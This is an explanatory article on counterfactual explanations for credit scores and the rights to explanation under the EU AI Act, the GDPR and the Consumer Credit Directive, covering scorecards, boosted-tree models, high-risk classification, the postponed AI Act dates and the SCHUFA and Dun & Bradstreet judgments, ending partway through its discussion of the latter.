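# Counterfactual explanations and the right to explanation for credit scoring in EU law

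## Credit scores, refusals and the kinds of explanation

A credit score is a number, rank or label that represents how likely a person is to repay a debt. Lenders use scores to decide who gets a loan and on what terms. In the European Union, a person whom a lender turns down because of a score can have several overlapping rights to an explanation. The lender can explain the refusal by stating what changes in the applicant's data, such as a higher income or a smaller debt, would have led it to approve the loan. Computer scientists call this a counterfactual explanation. Verma, Dickerson and Hines (2020), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning*, trace the idea to a 2017 proposal by Wachter and colleagues and review 39 papers with algorithms for producing such explanations.

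### From application to refusal

Suppose somebody applies online for a small instalment loan. The lender gets the applicant's income, occupation and other financial details from the application form, and their borrowing record from a credit bureau, a company that computes credit scores and supplies them to lenders and other businesses. The German bureau SCHUFA holds data on about 68 million people, nearly the country's whole adult population, according to *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by the federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv).

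SCHUFA says the data that can enter its industry-specific scores include past payment defaults, the number and type of existing credit contracts, credit activity in the last year, the length of the credit history and general data such as the date of birth. It stores nothing on income, occupation or financial situation, so the lender has to collect this information itself. This gap probably explains some odd-looking results. One consumer in the vzbv report had more than 300,000 euros available and no debts, and felt harmed by a score of 695 on a scale from 100 to 999.

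A model then uses the data to estimate the risk that the applicant will default. *When an algorithm decides on the loan* (2023), a study by the German financial supervisor BaFin, describes how such models are built from past loan applications, together with the decisions on them or how the loans turned out. The model finds statistical patterns in these records and applies them to the new applicant. A bureau's score is often one of several inputs to the lender's model. In *Role of supervisors in the use of credit scores* (2019), BaFin wrote that it expects banks to use their own findings and not to rely on an external score alone.

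The lender compares the score with a cut-off, approves applicants above it and refuses those below. The lender sets the cut-off according to how much risk it will accept, and the bureau has no part in that decision. SCHUFA tells consumers that it cannot say which score will lead to a contract, because each company follows its own guideline. A guideline may also contain rules that override the score, such as refusing everyone with an open insolvency. If a lender refused an applicant under such a rule, an explanation of the score would not include the reason for the refusal.

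Sometimes staff look at the case as well. BaFin found that some German banks processed instalment loans fully automatically and that employees stepped in mostly for new clients, where they might document the rating, confirm the conditions and enter them in the contract. For building loans, staff checked the data and the value of the property even when the bank sent its decision within minutes.

Newer evidence comes from *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025), the European Central Bank's summary of its meetings with 13 banks, ten of which used AI for credit scoring. The models mostly supported human decisions, but small retail loans often went through automatically. Banks also meant different things by a "human in the loop". At some of them, the human only explained the decision to customers who asked. Someone in that role probably depends on whatever explanation the system supplies. The banks'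 accounts are self-reported, and Singh, Schupbach and colleagues (2025) warn in *AI's impact on banking* against generalising from such a small sample.

### Scorecards and boosted trees

How hard a score is to explain depends a good deal on the kind of model behind it. The traditional kind is the scorecard, a table that gives points for each characteristic of the applicant; the sum of the points is the score. Statistical credit scoring goes back to 1941, when Durand applied discriminant analysis to instalment lending, as *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) recounts. The usual method today is logistic regression, which has this form:

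log((1 − p) / p) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ

Here p is the probability of default, the x's are the applicant's characteristics, and the b's are weights that the method fits to past data. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of repayment. Hashemi and Fathi (2020), in *PermuteAttack*, show how a lender converts these odds into points. It picks an anchor, for example 600 points for odds of 20 to 1, and a number of points that doubles the odds, for example 15. Then:

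score = 600 + (15 / log 2) × log(odds / 20)

Scores of 600, 615 and 630 stand for repayment odds of 20 to 1, 40 to 1 and 80 to 1, or default risks of about 4.8, 2.4 and 1.2 percent. The score is the log-odds multiplied by one constant and added to another. Because the log-odds are a sum, each characteristic adds its own number of points regardless of the rest of the record. Lenders often sort a characteristic's values into bands first. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) describes the conventional method, in which each band has a "weight of evidence", a value that reflects how common the band is among people who repaid and among people who defaulted. Multiplying this value by the regression coefficient gives the band's contribution to the score.

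SCHUFA's newest score is an additive score that consumers can calculate themselves from the published points for its twelve criteria. A current address held for up to seven months earns no points, and one held for at least 20 years earns the full 94. Someone who has made no inquiries about current accounts or credit cards in the past twelve months gets 117 points, while three or more inquiries reduce this to zero. The heaviest criterion is a clean payment record, at 264 points, according to the law firm PwC Legal. A person who has resolved a recorded payment problem gets 100 points at first and 152 after two years, but SCHUFA computes no score while the problem is unresolved. SCHUFA reports that about 25 percent of the companies that used its industry scores have switched to the new score, and the rest have until the end of 2028 to do so.

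SCHUFA calls this the world's first completely transparent score for creditworthiness checks. Consumers who went to advice centres between March and May 2026 were more critical. One in Saxony complained that people could not see which factors had changed their score or how to improve it. vzbv selected especially striking cases, so they do not show how common the complaint is. But they do suggest that a published points table can still leave a person without an explanation of a particular result.

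Gradient boosting instead builds a score from many decision trees. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the applicant's debt is above 5,000 euros or whether they have missed a payment, that ends in a number. The algorithm fits one small tree to the training data, measures the remaining errors, fits another tree to reduce them, and repeats this, often for hundreds of rounds. The score is the sum of the numbers from all the trees. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) counts XGBoost, an optimised implementation of gradient boosting, among the best-performing black-box models for credit scoring.

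The difficulty comes from trees that test more than one characteristic. Suppose a tree subtracts 0.5 from the score only if the applicant has missed a payment and has spent less than two years in their present job. The effect of a missed payment then depends on how long the applicant has been in the job. In a model with hundreds of such trees, no single number describes that effect, which is why there is, as *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* puts it, "no scorecard-style coefficient table to give a regulator".

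A boosted model can be explainable. *Gradient Boosted Risk Scores* (2026) presents one made of decision stumps, which are trees with a single test each. Because each stump uses only one characteristic, their sum can be rewritten as a points table that a person can work through by hand. The paper reports a minimal loss of performance in many cases compared with opaque boosted models.

Opaque models can be more accurate, which gives lenders a reason to use them. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* reports that in a 2015 benchmark of 41 classification methods by Lessmann and colleagues, methods that combine many models gained 3 to 5 points of AUC. AUC measures how often a model ranks a randomly chosen good borrower above a randomly chosen defaulter. The credit bureau SCHUFA names logistic regression and gradient tree boosting as its current methods,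 while its competitor CRIF names only logistic regression. Singh and colleagues write that models built from decision trees were the main AI method for credit scoring among the banks in the ECB workshops, and that a few banks seemed unable to see fully how some of their models reached their results.

### An example applicant

A small invented formula makes the different kinds of explanation easier to compare. It has the additive shape of a scorecard, with four inputs, and the lender approves every application that scores 0 or above:

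Score = −2.0 + 1.0 × monthly income (thousand euros) − 0.2 × debt (thousand euros) − 0.8 × missed payments in the last 12 months + 0.1 × years in present job

The example applicant earns 2,400 euros a month, owes 6,000 euros, has missed one payment in the last 12 months and has been in the same job for four years.

| Input | Applicant's value | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | – | – | −2.0 |
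| Monthly income (thousand euros) | 2.4 | +1.0 | +2.4 |
| Debt (thousand euros) | 6 | −0.2 | −1.2 |
| Missed payments | 1 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Years in present job | 4 | +0.1 | +0.4 |
| **Score** | | | **−1.2** |

The score is 1.2 below the cut-off, so the lender refuses credit. No lender uses this formula, and its weights are not based on data. A real model has more inputs and may be much more complex.

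### Kinds of explanation

A global explanation describes how a model works in general. The invented formula is its own global explanation, since it shows that a missed payment lowers anyone's score by 0.8, as much as 4,000 euros of extra debt does. A local explanation concerns one decision about one person, such as the fact that this applicant's debt took 1.2 off the score. Lenders can calculate the local explanation from the global one if the model is additive, but they need a separate method for boosted trees.

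Feature attribution, one family of such methods, assigns each input a share of the responsibility for one output. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, gives the example of an applicant's age of 55 contributing 40 percent towards a rejection. LIME and SHAP dominate the literature. LIME fits a simple model to the complex one near the applicant's data and takes the shares from the simple model. SHAP takes the difference between the applicant's result and an average result and divides it among the inputs.

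The share of responsibility assigned to a factor depends on what the applicant is compared with. The example applicant's income adds 2.4 to the score compared with having no income, but subtracts 0.6 compared with earning 3,000 euros. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* shows this effect in a credit model. When the comparison narrows to successful applicants with a more similar history of late payments, the use of revolving credit becomes the largest contribution to the bad score.

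A counterfactual explanation states changes to a person's data that would have changed the model's decision. For the example applicant, one explanation is: "If your monthly income had been 3,600 euros instead of 2,400, and everything else had been the same, we would have approved the loan." An income of 3.6 thousand euros gives a score of −2.0 + 3.6 − 1.2 − 0.8 + 0.4 = 0, exactly at the cut-off. Anyone can calculate this income by hand, but a complex model requires a search algorithm. The algorithm may only need to submit altered data and read the result, so the lender can produce the explanation without disclosing the model.

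The original proposal, as quoted by Hashemi and Fathi, set three aims for explanations: to help people understand why a decision was reached, to give them grounds to contest it, and to show them what could change to get a better result. Verma and colleagues claim less for counterfactuals on the first aim. They imagine an applicant, Alice, who wants to know why a bank denied her a mortgage and what she could do differently. "Your credit score was too low" answers her first question. A counterfactual answers the second but, in their view, does not explicitly address the first. The earlier sentence about income partly supports this view. It tells the applicant that income matters and how far it fell short, but leaves out the missed payment, which alone accounts for two thirds of the shortfall.

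Recourse is narrower than a counterfactual because it covers only steps that a person can take to obtain a favourable decision later. Górski's 55-year-old might learn that the bank would have approved an applicant aged 50 or younger. That counterfactual is correct but useless as advice, though it might help in a discrimination claim. Cancelling some credit cards would be recourse. Verma and colleagues consider the distinction between recourse and counterfactuals blurred because many newer algorithms exclude changes that nobody can make. It still matters for the example applicant, who may have no way to raise a salary by half. The promise of a later approval also holds only if the model is the same when the person applies again. None of the banks in the ECB workshops let a model keep learning after deployment, but lenders do retrain and replace their models.

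### Three EU laws

Three pieces of EU legislation, a mix of regulations and directives, give a refused applicant something to invoke. A regulation applies directly in every member state, while a directive sets a result that each member state must pass national law to achieve.

- The AI Act, a regulation of 2024, puts its strictest duties short of a ban on high-risk AI systems, among them systems that assess the creditworthiness of individuals, and its Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that rest on such systems.
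- The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people in Article 15 to information about the data that companies hold on them and about automated decisions, and protects them in Article 22 against decisions that a machine takes alone.
- The Consumer Credit Directive of 2023 gives borrowers, in Article 18(8), a clear and comprehensible explanation of a creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data.

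The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), or Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July 2026 and postponed its high-risk rules. Germany's act to transpose the Consumer Credit Directive also added a section on scoring, § 37a, to the Federal Data Protection Act, with effect from November 2026, as vzbv notes. People in Germany still enforce their individual rights over scoring through the GDPR.

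The AI Act also divides responsibility between providers and deployers, which the European Commission's *Article 3* page defines. A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority. If a bank buys a finished scoring system from a specialist firm, the bank is the deployer and the firm is the provider. A bank that builds a model for its own use, as banks in the ECB sample usually did, is both. Applicants hold the Article 86 right against the deployer, so they have to know who used the system, which is not always obvious when a bureau computes the score and a bank sends the refusal.

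## When a credit-scoring system counts as high-risk

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation only if the decision is based on a high-risk AI system from Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses. A refused credit applicant therefore has this right only if the lender's scoring system is an AI system, it matches the Annex III entry on credit, and its provider cannot claim an exemption. Even then, whether the Act covers the system can depend on when it came into use.

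The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give the most detailed guidance on classification. The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 July, according to *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. A final text may change the draft's examples. It will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

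### Is a scorecard an AI system?

Under Article 3(1), an AI system is a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions. It may, but need not, adapt after deployment. The Commission's AI Act Service Desk refers to recital 12 for the techniques that allow this inference. They include machine learning, in which a system learns from data how to reach an objective, and approaches that reason from rules and facts that human experts have encoded.

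Gradient-boosted trees meet the AI Act's definition of an AI system fairly easily, since an algorithm builds them from past loans. Logistic regression is harder to classify. Its weights also come from past data, which looks like learning in the sense of recital 12, but once a lender has fixed the weights, the system only multiplies, adds and compares the result with a cut-off.

The Commission added to the doubt in February 2025 with its guidelines on the definition of an AI system. The guidelines mention linear and logistic regression in a passage excluding systems that improve mathematical optimisation, or that speed up or approximate established optimisation methods. The Commission excludes these systems because, in its view, they do not go beyond basic data processing, even though they can infer. A lender could read this as excluding every scorecard that uses logistic regression.

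That reading probably goes too far. A credit score is a prediction about a person, and predictions are the first kind of output listed in Article 3(1). Excluding the usual method for scorecards would also mean that the Act's entry on credit scoring covered much less. The case for exclusion rests mainly on risk. The high-risk rules address bias, unpredictable behaviour and a lack of transparency, according to recital 37 of the Digital Omnibus on AI. A fixed formula that anyone can check is predictable and transparent, but it can still be biased.

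The 2026 draft leaves open whether a credit-scoring system that uses logistic regression is an AI system. Its section on credit scoring does not mention logistic regression. The most relevant passage is a footnote about apps that match voters with political parties. The European Commission writes there that such an app is not an AI system if it only does rule-based or purely statistical matching, for example with a static questionnaire and fixed scoring.

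SCHUFA's newest score, which has a published points table, resembles such a questionnaire, as does the formula for the example applicant. Nobody fitted the formula's weights to data, so there is a good case that it is not an AI system. If a lender had obtained the same weights from a regression on past loans, the classification would be open to dispute, even though the arithmetic would be identical. A lender's own system can still fall under the Act if it uses a simple bureau score. For example, if a bank uses the score as one of several inputs to a boosted model, that model is itself an AI system.

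### Point 5(b) of Annex III

Point 5(b) covers AI systems intended to evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons or establish their credit score, except those used to detect financial fraud. In the draft, evaluating creditworthiness means assessing a person's ability and willingness to pay. The Commission reviewed Annex III in May 2026 and saw no need for immediate changes, as the Future of Privacy Forum notes.

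The classification depends on the provider's intended purpose, as shown by the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. A provider whose examples or marketing promote credit scoring cannot avoid the high-risk category by excluding that use in its terms of service. Human involvement does not affect whether a system falls under point 5(b), so the banks in the ECB workshops whose staff made the final decisions are not exempt for that reason.

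The draft's main examples for credit are these:

| System | High-risk? | Condition or reason |
|---|---|---|
| Score for a consumer loan or mortgage | Yes | It supports the decision on credit |
| Bureau score that a lender, landlord or telecoms company uses | Yes | The deployer and the company that decides can be different |
| Scoring and pricing in one integrated system | Yes | It assesses creditworthiness as well as setting the price |
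| Pricing alone | No | Even if it relies on a credit score |
| Fraud detection | No | Fraud detection must be the main intended use |
| Monitoring of loans already granted | No | Solely for internal prudential purposes |
| Margin credit, premium credit cards, leisure or travel loans | No | The system must serve only non-essential products |
| Valuation of collateral | No | It looks only at the asset |
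| Help for applicants, or handling of complaints | No | It takes no part in assessing creditworthiness |

Under the second row, a credit bureau that runs a scoring system and sells the scores is the deployer of a high-risk system, even though other companies use the scores to make their decisions.

The exclusion of leisure loans is less secure. Annex III places point 5(b) under the heading of access to essential services, and recital 58 refers to access to financial resources, housing, electricity and telecommunications, and to the risk of discrimination. From this the Commission infers that ordinary loans, mortgages and credit lines are essential but a holiday loan is not, although the text of point 5(b) contains no such limit. A few pages later, when discussing banks' capital models, the Commission argues that fraud detection is the only exception in point 5(b). A court could apply the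 same argument to holiday loans. The practical effect would probably be modest, because a system intended for both kinds of loan is already high-risk, and the provider has to show the authorities that its system serves only non-essential products.

A system that scores sole traders or freelancers for business credit can fall under point 5(b), because they are natural persons. But the Commission would exclude a system that uses only business data to score the owner of a small business. It would also exclude the assessment of an owner who personally backs a loan to their company, because the company is the main beneficiary.

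Under the internal ratings-based (IRB) approach, a bank uses its own risk models to calculate how much capital it must hold against its loans. Recital 58 places AI systems used for this calculation outside the high-risk category. But the draft treats such a system as high-risk if it also decides who gets a loan, whatever its main purpose. If a bank uses separate systems for capital calculation and credit scoring, only the credit-scoring system is high-risk, even if it takes the IRB system's output as an input.

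That distinction could matter a good deal for explanations. If a bank put nearly all of its modelling into the IRB system and added a thin scoring layer on top, an applicant given an explanation of only that layer might learn only that the internal rating was too low. Elsewhere in the draft, the Commission blocks this sort of arrangement for AI systems in general by treating systems that jointly influence a decision about a person as one system. It leaves the boundary between IRB and scoring systems to case-by-case assessment, so a bank could not be sure that the two would be treated as separate.

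The last row of the table is relevant to counterfactual explanations because the Commission's example is a tool that gives applicants "dynamic feedback on how specific answers may influence the likelihood of approval". Software that told the example applicant, before the application, that an income of 3,600 euros would be enough would do this. Such a tool is outside point 5(b), but the scoring model it queries remains high-risk. The Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as those on accuracy and risk management, would probably apply to the model and not to separate software that only explains its results. Complaint-handling systems are also outside point 5(b), provided they do not reassess the applicant.

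### Why the exemption does not help

Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt an Annex III system that does not materially influence decisions. The provider can rely on any one of four grounds:

- the system performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of an activity that a human has already completed;
- it detects patterns in past decisions, or deviations from them, and does not replace or influence the human assessment without proper review;
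- it does preparatory work for an assessment.

The provider makes this assessment itself and must document it before putting the system on the market. It must also register the system in an EU database, although the Omnibus shortened the list of details it must enter.

None of these grounds applies to a credit-scoring system that profiles people. The AI Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, which the draft breaks into three elements: automated processing, the use of personal data, and the aim of evaluating personal aspects of a human being. The European Commission lists economic situation, reliability and behaviour among these aspects. Sorting people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, because it may involve no prediction or judgement. A credit score does involve a prediction, and the Court of Justice treated SCHUFA's scoring as profiling in its 2023 ruling. It is hard to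 think of a credit score for individuals that this rule would not cover.

The score would have difficulty meeting the four grounds anyway. Under the draft, attaching a score or ranking to data is not a narrow procedural task, and a specific recommendation or evaluation does not count as preparatory work. Describing the score as advice to a loan officer therefore does not help a bank avoid the high-risk classification.

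The exemption could still cover software that supports credit scoring, such as a tool that only turns scanned payslips into text, finds duplicate documents or flags incomplete forms. The tool would lose the exemption if it ranked documents by usefulness, or if it formed part of a larger system whose combined output influenced the decision.

### The postponed dates

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its parts apply from different dates. After the amendments, the main ones are:

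| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions and the first prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules on general-purpose AI models, governance and most penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Everything for which Article 113 sets no other date |
| 2 December 2026 | New prohibitions on AI-generated intimate images and child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3, for Annex III systems, including credit scoring |
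| 2 August 2028 | The same sections for AI in products regulated under Annex I |

Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III contain the classification rules, the requirements for high-risk systems and the duties of their providers and deployers. These sections were originally due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed tying the start to the availability of technical standards, with a maximum delay of 16 months. Parliament and the Council instead chose a fixed date at the end of those 16 months, 2 December 2027. The Omnibus containing this change entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline.

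The official reasons for the delay were missing standards and the slow creation of national authorities, both of which are real problems. *AI Act* (European Parliament Research, 2025, updated October 2026) reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. One standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, when the others were still under development. Clancy (2026) reports in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that the banks were pleased with the extra time.

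### Models already in use

The postponement also moved the cut-off date for existing systems, which may matter more to borrowers. Under Article 111(2), the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already on the market or in service before the cut-off only if the systems' design changes significantly from that date onwards. The cut-off was originally 2 August 2026. The amended article instead refers to the date on which Chapter III applies under Article 113, which is 2 December 2027 for credit scoring. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, a law firm's guide, also gives the new date for existing systems. Lenders thus gained 16 more months to put models into service before the cut-off.

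Suppose a bank starts using a boosted scoring model in March 2027 and does not change its design. An applicant refused in 2029 on the basis of that model would probably have no right under Article 86, because Article 111(2) limits how the whole Regulation, except the prohibitions in Article 5, applies to operators, and the Act's definition of operators includes deployers. If the bank instead launched the model in January 2028, the applicant would have the right.

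The effect could last longer for scoring software that a specialist firm sells to many lenders. According to recital 39 of the Omnibus, the date that counts is when the first unit of a "type and model" of system came onto the market or into service. If one bank used the software before 2 December 2027, the firm could keep supplying the same version to new customers after that date without extra obligations. A lender that bought it in 2029 could also be outside the Act.

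How long this protection lasts depends on what counts as a significant change. The Act does not give a test for credit models. For banks, the European Commission writes in the draft that the existing definition of a material change under the IRB rules will be relevant. Replacing a logistic regression with boosted trees would surely count as a change in design. Lenders also routinely refit the same formula to newer data, which is harder to classify. Credit bureaus and lenders without IRB models have no such definition, so they face more uncertainty.

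The protection has two limits. First, high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if nobody changes them, which could include scoring for some publicly run loan schemes. Second, loading a new version of an IRB model onto a bank's servers may not be enough to meet the cut-off. Under the draft, a changed version that runs only in a non-live environment while the bank waits for approval is not yet in service, so it would seem to miss the cut-off if approval came after 2 December 2027.

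Most of the banks in the ECB workshops already had such models, so the rule could probably benefit many lenders. It also gives them a reason to launch new models before December 2027 and to avoid redesigning them afterwards. But competition and changes in borrowers' behaviour give them reasons to redesign, since an old model gradually becomes less accurate.

### Can applicants use Article 86 before December 2027?

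Article 86 is in Chapter IX of the Act, among the remedies, and the Omnibus did not amend it. The current wording on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* page has no starting date. This caused no difficulty before the Omnibus, because the high-risk rules for credit scoring were due to start on 2 August 2026, the same date that the *Article 86* page on the independent website artificialintelligenceact.eu gave for the right. The two dates are now 16 months apart.

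One reading is that applicants have been able to use the Article 86 right to an explanation since 2 August 2026. Article 113 postpones Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which do not include Article 86. Lawmakers rewrote Article 113 in detail and could have added Article 86 to the postponed provisions. The reasons for the delay also apply poorly to Article 86, since a bank can explain a refusal without waiting for a European technical standard. Article 86 refers to systems "listed in Annex III", so a court could identify the systems from the Annex itself.

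The other reading is that the right in Article 86 has no effect until 2 December 2027, because no credit-scoring system is legally high-risk until then. Article 6 makes the systems in Annex III high-risk, with an exemption in Article 6(3), and it is part of the postponed Section 1. If Article 86 already had effect, it might cover minor tools that will be exempt once Article 6(3) applies, which lawmakers are unlikely to have wanted. Deployers would also have to explain systems before providers had any duty to give them instructions and documentation.

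Article 111(2) strengthens the second reading. Taken literally, it applies the Act to operators of systems that came into service before 2 December 2027 only if those systems change significantly from that date. Every scoring system in use today falls into this group, and none can have met the condition yet. An applicant could reply that a grace period for old systems should begin when the new duties begin, and should not cancel a right already in force. Recital 39 gives this reply some support, because it discusses the grace period mostly in terms of certification and the provider's obligations. But the article itself is not limited to those matters, so the later date seems more likely for credit scoring.

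None of the 47 recitals of the Omnibus mentions Article 86, and descriptions of the new timetable do not settle whether that article is postponed. European Parliament Research gives 2 August 2026 for most of the Act and 2 December 2027 for the rules on Annex III systems, which fits either reading. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, comes closer to suggesting that it is postponed. It describes the postponement as covering "the provisions defining the legal framework for high-risk AI systems". That phrase is broad enough to include Article 86, but it comes from a general summary and is not a ruling on the right to an explanation.

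Enforcement would be uneven even on the reading that favours applicants. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, several member states had still not appointed authorities to supervise the Act when the Omnibus appeared. An applicant whom a bank refuses in December 2026 can ask for an explanation under Article 86, but a claim under the GDPR, which already applies regardless of the model's age, is much safer.

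## What the Court of Justice requires of an explanation of a credit score

The GDPR has applied since 2018 and covers credit scores whether or not the scoring system is high-risk under the AI Act. Its wording on explanations is brief, and the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has worked out much of its meaning for borrowers in two cases. *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), which lawyers usually call the SCHUFA judgment, is about who takes the decision when a credit bureau supplies a score and a bank then refuses a loan. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) is about what the explanation has to contain.

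### The wording of the GDPR

Under Article 22(1), people need not accept a decision "based solely on automated processing" (which can include profiling) if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Under Article 22(2), a controller (the company or authority that decides why and how to process personal data) may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. Where the controller relies on a contract or consent, Article 22(3) entitles the person at least to obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision, but it does not mention an explanation.

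Article 15(1)(h), part of the right of access, lets people ask a controller whether it takes automated decisions of the kind described in Article 22 and, "at least in those cases", obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved". The controller must also tell them the significance and envisaged consequences of the processing. Articles 13 and 14 require controllers to provide the same information without being asked when they obtain somebody's data.

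The word "explanation" appears in recital 71, in the preamble. The recital gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a decision that people should be able to avoid. It also says that automated decisions should come with safeguards, including the right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment". Recitals help courts interpret a regulation, but they cannot create a right that its articles do not contain.

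Lawyers long disagreed about whether these texts gave people a right to have an individual decision explained. Sceptics pointed out that lawmakers had mentioned explanations in the recital but left them out of Article 22(3). They also read "the logic involved" as a general description of the system, since Articles 13 and 14 use the same words for information that a company gives before it makes a decision. Supporters of the right replied that people cannot contest a decision without knowing the reasons for it, and that they can make a request under Article 15 after the decision. In its 2025 judgment, the Court agreed with the supporters, although it found the right in Article 15 rather than Article 22.

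### When a bureau's score is itself a decision

A lender refused a loan to a woman whom the court papers call OQ, after SCHUFA had sent it negative information about her. OQ asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and demanded that it erase some entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave OQ her score and outlined its methods. It would not say which elements went into the calculation or how much weight each had, because it regarded these as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its business customers made the decisions.

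The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint in June 2020. OQ took the case to the Administrative Court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether calculating the score was already an automated decision under Article 22.

If SCHUFA was right that it had not made a decision, it owed OQ no information about the logic of the score. The bank had made the decision, but a bank generally does not know how the bureau calculated the score. The CJEU called this a gap in legal protection and interpreted Article 22 to close it.

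The Court of Justice held that Article 22(1) applies only if three conditions are met: there is a decision, the decision rests solely on automated processing, and it affects the person legally or in a similarly significant way. The GDPR does not define "decision", and the Court interpreted the word broadly to include the result of calculating somebody's creditworthiness. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced its scores automatically. The third condition was met because the Wiesbaden court had found that banks almost always refused a consumer's loan application when the score was too low.

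The CJEU therefore held that a bureau takes an automated decision when it calculates a score and a third party "draws strongly" on that score to establish, carry out or end a contract with the person. A comment on Verfassungsblog (2023) observes that the CJEU relied on the Wiesbaden court's description of how strongly lenders draw on the score. The judgment does not make every credit score an automated decision, so another court could hear different evidence about another bureau or group of lenders and reach the opposite result.

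The Court gave no percentage for "strongly", but elsewhere in the judgment it wrote of a score that plays a "determining role". If a bank refuses everybody whose bureau score is below 500, the score clearly plays that role. A second bank might enter the same score into its own model, together with income, debts and time in the present job, so that a high income can make up for a low score. Whether the score plays a determining role there would depend on how often a low score leads to a refusal in practice, which the applicant cannot observe. The same score from the same bureau could therefore be an automated decision when the first bank uses it but not when the second does.

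The second bank's applicants may still have a claim against the bank itself, because it takes an automated decision if its model refuses people without any human involvement. BaFin expects banks not to rely on an external score alone, which pushes lenders towards the second bank's approach and so probably makes claims against bureaus harder to prove.

Under the SCHUFA judgment, a credit bureau's score is already a decision under Article 22 if refusals nearly always follow from it, so having a bank employee sign the refusal does not necessarily take the score outside that article. The judgment does not decide whether the same applies when a bank calculates the score itself and an employee has the last word, as at many of the banks in the ECB workshops. The CJEU was concerned about a gap in protection when the company that knows the reasons is not the company that refuses the loan, but a bank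 with its own model has both roles. A court could still extend the reasoning to an employee who merely confirms the model's result.

### What the SCHUFA judgment means for bureaus

Article 22(1) is a prohibition in principle, and it applies even if the person never invokes it. A bureau whose scores fall under it therefore needs one of the three exceptions. For SCHUFA, the Wiesbaden court thought only § 31 of the German Federal Data Protection Act could provide one. It had serious doubts about § 31, because the provision regulates the use of a score but not its calculation.

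The CJEU left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether § 31 could authorise SCHUFA's scoring, but it set conditions for any national law that does so. The law must provide safeguards, including human intervention and a way to challenge the decision. It must also respect the GDPR's general principles and its list of lawful grounds for processing, and it may not fix in advance the balance between the interests of bureaus and consumers. If § 31 did not meet these conditions, SCHUFA would have no legal basis for its scoring and would breach the prohibition. The same conditions apply to § 37a, Germany's new scoring provision, if a bureau relies on it to authorise its scoring.

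In 2023 the Court listed the minimum safeguards as human intervention, the chance to express a view and the right to challenge the decision, but it left out the explanation that recital 71 mentions alongside them. It recognised a right to an explanation later, in the case from Vienna.

### The refused phone contract

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused to sign or extend a contract costing 10 euros a month with a customer, CK. According to an automated assessment by the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet Austria, then called Bisnode, her finances were not good enough. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the bureau to give her meaningful information about the logic involved.

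Dun & Bradstreet went to the Federal Administrative Court and argued that anything beyond what it had already told CK was a protected trade secret. It lost in October 2019. The bureau had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the judges found that this did not enable her to understand how her score was produced. The decision became final, but the bureau sent her nothing more. The city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the decision, refused because it considered that the bureau had already done enough. CK then sued in the Administrative Court in Vienna.

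That court appointed an expert to help it work out what Dun & Bradstreet should hand over. The expert's minimum list included the personal data behind each factor (such as date of birth, address and sex), the mathematical formula, the value CK had received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores the bureau had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and the six months after hers, so that CK could check this information.

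Checking the explanation mattered in this case because the information that the bureau had sent to CK, including a score, showed that she had very good credit standing. Yet she had been refused on the assessment that she could not afford 10 euros a month. The Vienna court feared that if people could not verify an explanation, a controller could give them a wrong one.

In February 2022 the court referred several questions to the CJEU. It asked what information must contain to be "meaningful", and whether it must enable the person to contest the decision in a "real, profound and promising way". It also asked whether the person must be able to verify the information, and what should happen if it includes trade secrets or other people's data. The CJEU suspended the case until it had decided SCHUFA, and gave judgment on 27 February 2025.

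### "Procedure and principles actually applied"

The CJEU ruled that an applicant can require the controller to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" in using their personal data to reach a specific result, such as a credit profile. The explanation must give relevant information in a concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form.

The phrase comes from the judges' comparison of the GDPR's language versions. Where the English text has "logic", the Czech has a word for procedure and the Polish a word for principles. The translations of "meaningful" also vary. Some versions use a word closer to "useful" or "relevant", while the English and German words can refer to both how intelligible the information is and how valuable it is. The Court treated these meanings as complementary, so the information must be both understandable and useful.

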